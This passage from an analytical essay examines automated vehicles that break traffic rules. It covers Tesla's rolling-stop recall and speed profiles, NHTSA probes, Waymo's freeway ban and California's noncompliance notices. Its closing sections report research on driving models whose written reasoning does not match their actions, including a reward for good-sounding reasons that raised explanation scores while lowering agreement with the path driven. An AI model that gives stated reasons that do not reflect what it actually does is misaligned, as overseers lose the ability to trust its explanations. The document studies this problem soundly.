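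The policymaker's score falls below the threshold of 0.7 only when the car is 1.8 metres over the line, roughly the width of a car, while the driver's falls below it after less than 12 seconds of close following. So although applying the same threshold to all three people looks impartial, the engineers have in effect decided how many seconds of delay to a passenger justify each metre the car moves into the opposite lane.

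### Delay and comfort as reasons to cross

In the simulation, the driver's score triggered the new plan, so the car crossed the line because someone inside had waited too long. The European experts ruled out this justification. A designer who agrees with them could delete the driver's score from the supervision program, but the car in the worked example would then stay behind the bicycle indefinitely, since the cyclist and the policymaker are both fully satisfied.

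Deleting the wish to arrive early from the companion paper's formula is harder, because if the driver's weight is zero, the balance function is zero too, and every path gets a total of zero. The function is meant to ensure that nobody is ignored, but a designer can exclude one of a person's reasons without ignoring the person. The passenger's wish to arrive unhurt should count even if the wish to arrive early should not. A designer could keep the passenger in the formula by scoring safety instead of time.

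The cyclist's comfort is a better reason, particularly if it reflects a real sense of danger, but it may not justify crossing either. If the car drops back to 9 metres, the cyclist's score returns to 1 and the car breaks no rule. A careful driver would probably try this first and consider crossing only if waiting remained dangerous, for instance because drivers behind had started to overtake both the car and the bicycle. The planner responds to a low score by reducing the penalty for using the forbidden lane, so it may plan to cross even when dropping back would be enough.

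### A number in place of a reason

If the car drops back a little further, to 13 metres, and stays there for an hour, the driver's score also becomes 1, because it counts only time spent within 12 metres. The program then rates all three people as fully satisfied, even though the passenger has missed the meeting. Time spent within 12 metres usually goes along with delay, but here the car is delayed without being that close.

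Evans and colleagues point out that a machine has no knowledge of the reasons behind its designers' choices, so nothing in the vehicle could detect this mistake. But people also rely on such stand-ins. A driver who keeps two seconds behind the car in front rarely thinks about braking distances. A vehicle tracks a reason if the number standing in for it changes when the reason does, in the situations the vehicle will actually meet. An engineer could fix the driver's score by comparing the expected arrival time with the planned one.

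Someone first has to find these errors, and tracing requires a person who answers for those that remain. Simple formulas make errors easier to find. Anyone with a calculator can discover that the program treats an hour at 13 metres as no delay, or that no ordinary pass satisfies its cyclist. The researchers discovered that GPT-4.1 was sensitive to the length of its own explanation only because they had thought to vary that length.

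## Tesla and Waymo: how vehicles break rules on American streets

The Delft researchers published their formulas, so anyone can look for errors in them. Companies rarely publish anything comparable about the vehicles they sell or operate. When one of those vehicles breaks a traffic rule, outsiders usually have to infer the cause from a video, a complaint or a crash report. There are three main possibilities:

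- wrong perception: the vehicle misses a stop sign, or takes a red light for a green one;
- wrong rule: the vehicle sees the scene correctly, but its program lacks the relevant rule or contains a faulty version of it;
- wrong weighing: the vehicle has the facts and the rule right, but something less important outweighs the rule.

The reasoning that Santoni de Sio's condition covers fails only when a driver weighs reasons wrongly. A driver who misses a stop sign behind a hedge may be careless, but she has not decided that something else matters more than stopping.

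Most of the Tesla cases involve Full Self-Driving, in which a human driver supervises and remains legally responsible. But the software selects the manoeuvres, so one can still ask what reasons its behaviour follows.

### Rolling through stop signs

At an American all-way stop, drivers on every approaching road must come to a halt before they enter the junction. On 20 October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this:

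1. the driver had switched the feature on in the settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
4. it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. it had a sufficient view as it approached;
7. every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

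People at Tesla had weighed the duty to stop against something else and decided that the car could disregard it under these conditions. The software had to recognise the all-way stop before it could use the feature, and the car obeyed the rule whenever a condition failed, so neither faulty perception nor an oversight by the engineers explains the behaviour. At the junction, the car only checked whether the conditions were met, without doing any weighing of its own.

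Like a responsible driver, a car using the checklist would stop for a child on a bicycle, for a hedge that blocked the view, or on a fast road. But the fourth condition mentions only moving cars. Read literally, it would let the car roll in front of somebody already waiting at another stop line and about to pull out. Tesla's word "relevant" leaves room for other checks, so the actual software may have handled this better.

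A more serious weakness is that the conditions describe only when rolling is not too dangerous and include no reason to roll. One conceivable safety reason is to avoid the rear-end collisions that Reed and colleagues mention. But if Tesla had wanted to prevent those, the car should have checked whether anyone was following it. None of the seven conditions requires this check, so the car would have rolled through even on an empty road.

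That leaves time and comfort, and the time saved is tiny. Suppose the car would otherwise have braked to a stop from 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) and then accelerated back to that speed, both at 2 metres per second squared. Braking and accelerating would each take 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 seconds, so together they would take 2.5 seconds and cover about 3.1 metres. A car rolling at a steady 5.6 mph covers that distance in 1.25 seconds. Rolling therefore saves about 1.25 seconds, plus any time the car would have stood still.

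The European experts excluded reasons of this kind. The first condition is also hard to justify on safety grounds, because any danger from traffic behind the car would not depend on the owner's settings. The feature worked much like the "ethical knob" that Reed and colleagues reject, because the owner chose whether the car had to obey stop signs.

Tesla discussed the feature with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety, on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, exactly fifteen months after the feature's release, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. It estimated that all of them had the defect, since the feature was working as designed. Tesla switched the feature off with a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

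Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. It wrote in its recall report that entering the junction without stopping "may increase the risk of collision", and NHTSA gave a similar reason in its recall letter. Neither compared the risk of rolling under the seven conditions with the risk of stopping. If only expected harm counts, their argument for the recall is weak. It is stronger if rules also allocate power, as Schauer argues. Lawmakers could exempt slow cars at quiet junctions from stopping, but Tesla had granted its customers that exemption itself.

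### How far over the speed limit

The rolling stop was easy to criticise because Tesla had written down the conditions for it. Tesla's current software is harder to examine. In the Model S owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers using *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* never to predict where the car will stop or continue at an intersection, because its behaviour "may appear inconsistent".

The manual describes five speed profiles:

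| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At "normal speed", adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes still |

The car's speed depends on the posted limit, the profile, navigation data, the speed of surrounding vehicles and past data from other Teslas. The last two largely reflect what typical drivers do, so a car that relies on them will tend to speed where typical drivers speed.

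Drivers could set an exact margin above the speed limit until October 2025, when Tesla replaced that control with the profiles. More assertive profiles also have higher maximum speeds, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. News18a reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has called a maximum speed set by the driver an "anti-pattern", meaning a design engineers should avoid. He prefers to train the software to suit each user.

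Fred Lambert, who edits the electric-vehicle site Electrek, received a speeding ticket in Quebec less than two minutes after switching on Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), he writes that the car was in Standard mode and reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Lambert accepts that he was responsible. He thinks an automated system should be able to exceed the limit within reason, as people do. With the old control, he would have chosen a margin of 15 km/h over the limit, which would have kept the car to about 65 km/h.

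Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needed 2.4 times as much road to brake at 78 km/h as at 50. At 65 it would have needed 1.7 times as much. Lambert chose his preferred margin partly because police in Quebec usually tolerate it, but that reason would not justify to a pedestrian the extra distance the car needs to brake.

It is unclear what went wrong in the car. It may have detected the limit of 50 but wrongly given more weight to the speed of other traffic. It may also have taken the limit to be 80 and obeyed it, since 78 is just below that. Lambert knows other owners who have the same trouble on that road, which fits both explanations, because either a map error or a local habit of driving fast would affect every Tesla there. He does not mention what limit the car was displaying, which would help to tell the two apart.

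The change also makes it less clear who decided to speed. A driver who sets a margin of 15 km/h has chosen to exceed the limit by that amount and can fairly be held responsible for it, but one who selects "Standard" does not know how fast the car will go. When NHTSA asked Tesla about Mad Max in October 2025, it still called the human behind the wheel "fully responsible", according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). The driver therefore pays the fine but has little control over the speed except by taking over.

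Tesla's robotaxis raise the same problem, but there is no customer at the wheel to blame. They began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) soon linked them to violations of the city's traffic laws. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate robotaxis that allegedly speed in active school zones. The agency's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and mentions three links to videos but no crashes. NHTSA opened a file in October to decide whether to grant the petition.

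A school-zone speed limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. A robotaxi that speeds there may have failed to recognise that the limit was in force, or it may have recognised this and kept up with the traffic anyway. Both cases would look the same in a video taken from the pavement, but only in the second would the car have given the limit too little weight, and a responsible driver would consider that much worse.

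### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a broader investigation of Full Self-Driving on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The opening summary, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), describes three main groups:

| Alleged breach | Crash reports filed by Tesla | Complaints | Media reports |
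|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some reports allege more than one of these, so the rows overlap.

Several details suggest that the software misread the lights. Some drivers complained that the car's screen showed the wrong colour for the traffic light. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where the layout of the signals may have confused the software, and Tesla has since taken steps to address the problem there. It is less clear why, in some of the crashes, the car apparently came to a complete stop at the red light and then drove on. It may have then mistaken another lane's green light for its own, or it may have learned from recordings of human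 drivers that cars move off after a pause, without learning that the light has to change first.

None of the reported breaches looks justified. Crossing a double yellow line can be right, as in the parked-van example, but drivers complained of cars that crossed it while going straight or changed into an opposing lane with little warning. NHTSA mentions no obstacle or cyclist that might have explained this.

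Because a human is supposed to supervise the system, NHTSA mainly wants to know whether the car sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to intervene. Why the software acts that way is a secondary question.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA could still reveal much about the causes. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency requires Tesla to provide a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether the classification was correct, whether the system's perception conflicted with its map, and what movement it was planning. If the car classified a light as red and still planned to drive through it, misreading the light did not cause the violation.

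Telling whether the software followed a wrong rule or weighed competing considerations wrongly would require more information. None of the questions directly addresses what the software weighed against the red light, and Tesla may not be able to answer such a question if its neural network has no separate planning step.

Tesla told NHTSA in January 2026 that its keyword search had left 8,313 records for staff to read, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla expected to answer NHTSA's detailed questions for about ten incidents a week. NHTSA had already collected 80 complaints and reports, which would take eight weeks at that rate if each described a separate incident. Under Recommendation 4, a vehicle would be able to explain why it broke a rule, but here engineers reconstruct what happened months later.

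NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February for most of its answers, and Tesla warned that it would need a second extension for some of them. By April the two had held a series of meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The investigation appears to be still open. NHTSA moved a separate investigation, into how the system copes with poor visibility, to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

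Even when a company has given its data to the regulator, the public may learn little from it. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a car that was turning left, killing that car's 82-year-old driver. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that the Model 3's driver-assistance system had been engaged and that it held data from the car, but it redacted parts of the report. The system may have missed the sign, or detected it and continued, or the Tesla's driver may have pressed the accelerator. The public therefore doesn't know why this fatal breach happened, although it does know the seven precise conditions for a feature with no known crashes.

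### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no driver. It began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its vehicles drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

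The vehicles may not have recognised the cones or barriers as the edge of a closed area, which would be wrong perception. They may instead have recognised the cones but treated them as objects to steer around, which would be a wrong rule. Or the planning software may have given too much weight to staying on the route, which would be wrong weighing. Since three vehicles made the same mistake at the same closure, a random sensor fault is unlikely, and a flaw in their shared software or map is more plausible.

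The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow the traffic behind them, for example so that a crew can clear something from the road ahead. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video in which the car speeds past other traffic and comes dangerously close to a patrol car. It then appears to try to pass the patrol cars, at one point switching on its turn signal.

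The signal suggests that the car had detected the vehicles ahead and was planning to overtake them. Perhaps it did not recognise them as police cars, or its program had no rule for a traffic break. In either case, the mistake resembles overtaking the queue at a red light in the Stanford example. The speed and position of the vehicles ahead were not enough to show why they were going slowly.

A human driver who sees the same patrol cars takes them as an order to stay back, and for almost any journey that order settles the matter without any weighing. If the Waymo car had recognised the order and tried to overtake merely to keep up its speed, that would be a very serious case of wrong weighing. The video cannot rule this out. Waymo's records probably could, but in the statement quoted by the Associated Press, the company gave no cause for either incident and said only that the construction-zone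 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles in the state, barred Waymo from all California freeways on 11 November, calling the company's operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers both Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere else. It had been using them in five of its thirteen operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its taxis continued to run on ordinary streets.

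The DMV acted mainly because the problem kept recurring. Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and the incursions continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to correct them, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in the state in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Construction workers on the road rely on the closure to keep cars away, so even a rare incursion endangers people who have no reason to expect it.

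The ban removes the vehicles from the places where they broke the rules, without requiring anyone to identify which kind of failure occurred. The German government similarly proposed to exclude from an approved area any place where a system cannot follow the rules.

### A good safety record and a bad manoeuvre

Despite these incidents, Waymo reports in its own published comparisons that its cars have had roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

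Someone who counts only expected harm could use this figure to argue against the ban, since passengers who cannot take a driverless taxi on the freeway may get hurt more often if they travel with human drivers instead. But the figure mostly reflects driving on ordinary streets, because the company has used freeways for only a short part of its history. Its cars may be safer than human drivers on those streets but no safer beside a construction crew at 65 mph.

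The figure is also weak evidence of how the vehicles treat traffic rules. A driverless car could avoid most injury crashes because it can't be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, yet still misunderstand a police officer. The November incidents would not change the figure, since nobody reported an injury. Under Koopman and Widen's proposal for judging a "computer driver", Waymo could not use its average as a defence if one of its cars hit a construction worker.

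The safety figures are some reason not to infer too much from a handful of videos. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in November 2026, according to Maxwell, and a fleet that size will produce some alarming footage even if its cars rarely make serious mistakes. The closure incidents are stronger evidence because they recurred after Waymo had tried to prevent them.

### Eight thousand parking tickets

Parking provides much more data than freeways. Maxwell cites figures, obtained by the local news site Gazetteer SF, for Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco:

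- 2024: 589;
- 2025: 4,178;
- 1 January to 19 July 2026: 4,131.

The daily average rose from 11 tickets in 2025 to 21 in 2026, but the fleet also grew, so the number of tickets per car may not have risen. The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was using spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Others included double parking, obstructing traffic and blocking bicycle lanes, which can force cyclists to ride among moving cars.

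The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. Gerdes and Thornton listed the price of a ticket among the things human drivers weigh when deciding whether to follow a rule. For a fleet operator, such a fine can become a routine operating cost. Waymo pays through a city program for fleets, and its spokesperson said the company was working to improve its parking.

Waymo's cars received 577 tickets on one stretch of road near Pier 39. The first may have come from a sign that the car could not read or a mistake in its map. But after several dozen tickets at the same address, Waymo had enough information to stop its cars from pulling in there. From then on, the company's reasoning matters more than the vehicle's. Waymo may have had a safety reason, for instance if the only other place to let passengers out was a lane full of traffic. The ticket totals don't show whether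 it had such a reason or whether anybody considered it.

### What a notice of noncompliance does

A parking ticket can go to a vehicle's owner, but a ticket for running a red light normally goes to the driver, and a driverless taxi has none. Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a Notice of AV Noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks the state's Vehicle Code or a local traffic law. According to Maxwell, the notices cover general moving violations, such as running a red light or failing to yield to a pedestrian, as well as entering an active emergency scene.

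The procedure has three steps:

1. An officer issues the notice, and can request a priority review if the vehicle's behaviour was dangerous or could have been.
2. The manufacturer reports the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer requested a priority review.
3. The DMV can respond by restricting the size of the fleet, the area it serves, its speed or the conditions in which it operates.

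Companies must also staff an emergency line so that police and firefighters can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. In an emergency, local officials can order a company to clear its vehicles from an area within two minutes. Under the German arrangement, by contrast, the vehicle contacts a human before it breaks a rule. The emergency line will help when a taxi is blocking a fire engine, but it is too slow for a traffic break. A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds, and an officer weaving across a freeway can hardly stop to make a call.

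The notices resemble the third option in Recommendation 4, because in both cases the vehicle acts first and people judge it afterwards. But Maxwell's account of the Californian rules mentions only a duty to report the notice, not the explanation that Recommendation 4 requires. That report also goes to a licensing agency instead of a court, and the agency mainly considers whether the fleet is safe enough to keep operating.

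Suppose one driverless car crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen branch, and another drifts across the same line because its camera has lost the markings. An officer watching from a distance could issue two identical notices. If she notices the branch, she may use her discretion to let the first car go, as she would with a human driver, and the DMV may use its own to ask the company for its records. It is unclear whether a company could contest a notice by arguing that the breach was necessary, as Willer could in court.

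Notices also depend on an officer being there. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted a record of every decision not to comply with traffic rules, which would include breaches that nobody saw and those that turned out well. Notices will mostly record conspicuous breaches, so they would be a poor source for learning when a vehicle was right to break a rule.

The system seems better than court cases for finding repeated failures. A court case usually concerns a single violation, while the DMV can see that many cars with the same software have made the same mistake. The DMV can also act quickly. It restricted Waymo six days after the first November incident, whereas NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's traffic violations has lasted more than a year.

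One requirement of the freeway ban comes closer to Santoni de Sio's condition than the notices do. The ban stays in force until Waymo "demonstrates" to the DMV that it has corrected the problem, so somebody has to examine the vehicles before they return. But Waymo must show that its vehicles stay out of construction zones, and it could do that by programming them never to enter one. A vehicle programmed that way would satisfy the DMV but would stop even when a road worker was waving traffic through the cones.

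## Driving models that state their reasons

A program with a fixed rule about construction zones cannot handle a worker waving traffic through the cones. A model that can describe the scene in words might recognise the gesture and state why it is driving on. Several companies and research groups have built driving models that produce a reasoning trace, a text giving the model's stated reasons before or while it acts. This trace appears to be the explanation that Recommendation 4 requires.

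Reed and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a system trained on examples learns no principles for new situations and cannot justify its actions. Driving models that state their reasons are a test of this claim. Reed and colleagues also argued that no set of recordings covers every situation, because crashes are rare.

Reed and colleagues were describing the deep learning of the time, which worked well where examples were plentiful and badly in unusual or complex situations. They based their point about values mainly on a 2020 dissertation by Nadisha-Marie Aliman, which found that existing systems lacked the explanatory knowledge behind human morality. Reed and colleagues applied this finding to learning machines in general, although it was about the systems of 2020.

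Unlike those systems, language models learn from text, which can include highway codes, court judgments and arguments about why a rule exists. That text may explain the purpose of a solid line many times, whereas a network trained only on examples of cars staying behind solid lines has no access to the line's purpose. Training on such explanations does not guarantee that a language model will apply them well. *DriveQA*, a test based on American driving-knowledge questions, found that the models of 2025 often struggled with right of way.

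### From camera images to a path

A model that both writes and drives is a vision-language-action model. It typically works in three steps:

1. It converts camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, small units of data that it can process together with words.
2. It writes a reasoning trace, which may be one sentence or a long description of the scene.
3. It produces a path for the next few seconds, using both the trace and the original images.

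In the third step, the images affect the path directly as well as through the written reason, so the reason the model writes may not be what determines the path.

### A model that looks up the law

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, used a language model to judge manoeuvres but not to steer the car. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since surpassed, summarised the situation from the camera images. A search program then found the most relevant passages in a collection of documents. For Boston, the collection held city and state traffic law, the Massachusetts driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten norms, such as taking turns where two lanes merge.

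GPT-4o sorts the retrieved rules into mandatory rules and safety advice, and checks each available action against both. An action is compliant if it breaks no mandatory rule, and safe if it also follows the advice. The system chooses among the actions that are both compliant and safe.

The researchers tested it on 30 written situations, some of which depend on an exception to a familiar rule. In these four, GPT-4o judged the action correctly only when it had the retrieved text:

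| Action | With the retrieved text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a stopped school bus on a divided road | Compliant | Not compliant |
| Turn left on red from one one-way street into another | Compliant | Not compliant |
| Move onto the shoulder briefly with no emergency | Not compliant | Compliant |
| Overtake at an intersection | Not compliant | Compliant |

With retrieval, GPT-4o judged all 76 combinations of situation and action correctly, compared with 82% without it. The researchers drew the situations from Boston's regulations and driving manual, so the documents usually contained the answer, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The system also chose correctly in 32 of 35 real scenes. When the researchers replaced Boston's documents with Singapore's, it correctly treated a right turn on red as illegal without retraining. This is some evidence against the claim that a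 learned system has nothing to apply in a new place, although people supplied the rules.

Manas and colleagues compare the system to a driver who consults a manual. It can find a written exception, but it counts an action as safe only if the action obeys every mandatory rule, so breaking a rule can never be the safer choice under its definitions. Given the French decree, the system could approve straddling the line to pass a cyclist. Where no such exception exists, it would have to classify the same manoeuvre as unsafe, even if staying behind the bicycle were dangerous. A developer could add court judgments such as *Tedla* to the documents, and the model might then treat some breaches as lawful.

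Explaining its judgements also slows the system. It needed two seconds to judge the actions and explain its judgements in full, but 0.67 seconds to give only the verdicts and rule numbers. Cai and colleagues consider about one decision per second normal for choosing manoeuvres, so only the shorter output is fast enough. In their road test, a human drove the car while the system ran.

### Alpamayo-R1

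Nvidia's model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), produces the path itself. Nvidia drew on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and trained the model in three stages. The model first learned to predict the car's path for the next six seconds. It then learned to write reasons by training on 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a driving decision and its causes. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced several answers for the same scene, and training made the answers with higher scores more likely.

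The labels include what a model would need for the cyclist scene. Annotators chose each decision from a fixed list that includes the "out-of-lane nudge", a brief, intentional crossing of a lane line to leave more room around a hazard. They could list as a cause whether the line was dashed or solid. They could cite only what the cameras had already shown, so that a trace would not explain a decision by later events.

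However, the annotators also removed clips of illegal or unsafe driving. If they applied this rule literally, they discarded clips of careful drivers crossing a solid line to make room for a cyclist, the best available example of a justified breach. People labelled only about a tenth of the data, so some of these clips may remain in the rest.

Writing reasons improved the model's driving. In difficult scenes, the best of its six paths was on average 0.87 metres from the one the human driver took, compared with 0.99 metres for a version that wrote no reasons. It left the road in 11% of 75 demanding simulations, compared with 17% for the version without reasons. It also drove a test vehicle through city traffic without human intervention. The model took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, including 70 milliseconds to write the reasons.

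The reinforcement learning stage shows how a model's stated reasons can fail to match its driving. Nvidia tried different rewards on a small version of the model. A second AI model scored each reasoning trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference trace, and a simple program checked whether the path matched the decision in the trace.

| Training | Score for the reasons | Path matches the trace |
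|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 62% |
| Reward for good reasons only | 4.5 | 53% |
| Reward for good reasons and for matching | 4.5 | 85% |
| The same, plus a reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% |

In the second row, the model's stated reasons improved, but the car did less of what they described. A court that judged the vehicle by the quality of its explanations would have rated this version higher, with less justification. The reward for matching the car's path to the stated reasons corrected the problem in most cases, but a path can match those reasons without resulting from them.

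### A fallen tree and a solid line

The traces printed in *Alpamayo-R1* involve things like stop signs, traffic cones and pedestrians, and none shows a clear conflict between a traffic rule and safety. The example below is therefore invented. It adapts a scene from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), in which a fallen tree blocks a car's lane and a dashed line allows the car to change lanes.

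Suppose that the line is solid and the tree lies just beyond a bend, where a car that stopped could be hit from behind. The model produces this trace and then a path around the tree:

> A fallen tree blocks our lane just after a bend, and drivers behind may not see us in time if we stop. The center line is solid, but the opposite lane is clear, so we should cross the line briefly, pass the tree and return.

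A responsible driver could give the same account, which covers the danger of stopping, the rule, and whether the condition that makes breaking it acceptable is met. But the model may have passed the tree only because drivers in its training data pass obstacles, and added the sentence about traffic behind because people often write such sentences. Alpamayo-R1 used only two forward-facing cameras in Nvidia's tests, and with those it could not have seen whether anyone was following.

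An assessor could move the tree to a long, straight road, where drivers behind would see a stopped car in good time. If the danger from behind was decisive, the vehicle should be more likely to wait there. If it crosses just as promptly but no longer mentions that danger, the real reason was probably something else, perhaps one that the European experts exclude, such as saving time.

### Changing the reason

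Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves a model's driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selected its action. An annotator compared an Alpamayo model's reasoning traces in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The model's paths often improved even when its trace stayed the same or got worse, so at least some of the improvement seems not to have come from changes in the written reasoning.

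A more direct test is to change the trace, keep the images fixed and see whether the path changes. In September 2026, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of driving models, called for such experiments. The following month, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues reported experiments of this kind on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

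They stopped each model after it had written its trace, replaced the text and let the model produce a path. In one version, another language model rewrote the decision, so that "nudge left" might become "nudge right". In others, the researchers deleted the text or filled the space with meaningless dots. Any new wording might disturb a model slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

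effect of a change = shift in the path after the change − shift after the paraphrase

For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when the model received blank camera images. They also checked whether the original, unaltered path ended on the side that the original trace had named. These are the results for the three models they tested on the same set of real driving scenes, with shifts averaged over the whole path:

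| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 46% |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. The fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on another set of scenes, where telling it to do something different changed its path no more than rewording the text did. Alpamayo-1.5, a 2026 successor to Alpamayo-R1, responded most to meaning, but its largest response was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested here had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result does not contradict Nvidia's 85% figure.

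A fifth may be a better result than it sounds. Even a perfectly faithful model would not reach 100%, because any driver needs to see the road to follow it, and a changed decision to nudge left should move the car by perhaps half a metre. A model might also be right to ignore an altered trace, for example if the opposite lane is blocked according to the text but clear on the cameras. Ignoring the text would then be good driving, but the text would not explain the path, which would come from the images whatever the text contained.

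The last column also needs careful reading, because the researchers judged direction only by where the path ended. The Alpamayo models contradicted their stated direction about as often as they followed it, but a car that nudges left around a parked van and returns to its lane may not end up to the left. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about seven metres apart on a second set of scenes. This suggests that many of them were turns, which are much easier to classify.

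AutoVLA is still the most instructive case. Its path nearly always matched the decision in its reasoning trace, but rewriting that decision hardly changed the path. Agreement between the trace and the path therefore doesn't show that the model acted on its stated reasons.

### Changing the scene

The second kind of test changes the camera images but not the trace. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, along with their shadows and reflections. They did this for 104 to 164 objects per model and ran each model again on the edited images.

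None of the new traces described the missing object as still present, so the stated reasons do respond to the scene. But the path did not always change when the reason did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated a trace about nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, the trace changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same.

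*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on what was influencing the car and what would happen if the scene were different. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian stands beside the crosswalk and a van is parked on the shoulder. A responsible driver recognizes without effort that the car is proceeding because of the light, that the pedestrian isn't affecting it yet but would if she stepped out, and that the van is irrelevant.

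The best model, a general-purpose one not built for driving, answered 70.6% of 7,285 questions correctly, where guessing would have scored 45.8%. Across all 13 models, answering well had practically no correlation with predicting the driver's path accurately. UniDrive-VLA, a 2026 system, came closest to the human path but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. When AI graders scored the models' written reasoning, every model did worst at recognising the conditions its conclusion depended on. This is a serious weakness for deciding about exceptions to traffic rules, since an exception can depend on a condition, as in "cross only if the lane is clear".

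Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, 34 percentage points below the general model that Chembu and colleagues compared it with. They attribute losses this large to rewards that tie a model's reasoning to recorded paths. If they are right, training a model to make its reasons match its driving can make it worse at reasoning about causes. Some of the loss may come from the scoring program, which marked answers wrong when it could not read them.

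Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones, and the path did not change. They tested only one scene, so the modest effect that Manalu and colleagues found across hundreds of scenes is better evidence.

Evidence from language models outside driving is similar. Foutter and colleagues cite research that found unfaithful reasoning in everyday use as well as in artificial tests. Manalu and colleagues, drawing on the same field, caution that neither a model's failure to mention an influence nor its success on one particular test settles whether its stated reasoning is faithful. In the cyclist scene, GPT-4.1 was sensitive to the length of its own explanation, much as AutoVLA was sensitive to the mere presence of text.

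### What an assessor could demonstrate

Trained systems can offer explanations, contrary to what Reed and colleagues expected. But their doubt was partly right, because nobody can yet rely on those explanations to justify breaking a traffic rule. A reasoning trace alone therefore does not satisfy Santoni de Sio's word "demonstrably". Somebody has to check the trace, and a record showing that the car did what the trace described is not enough.

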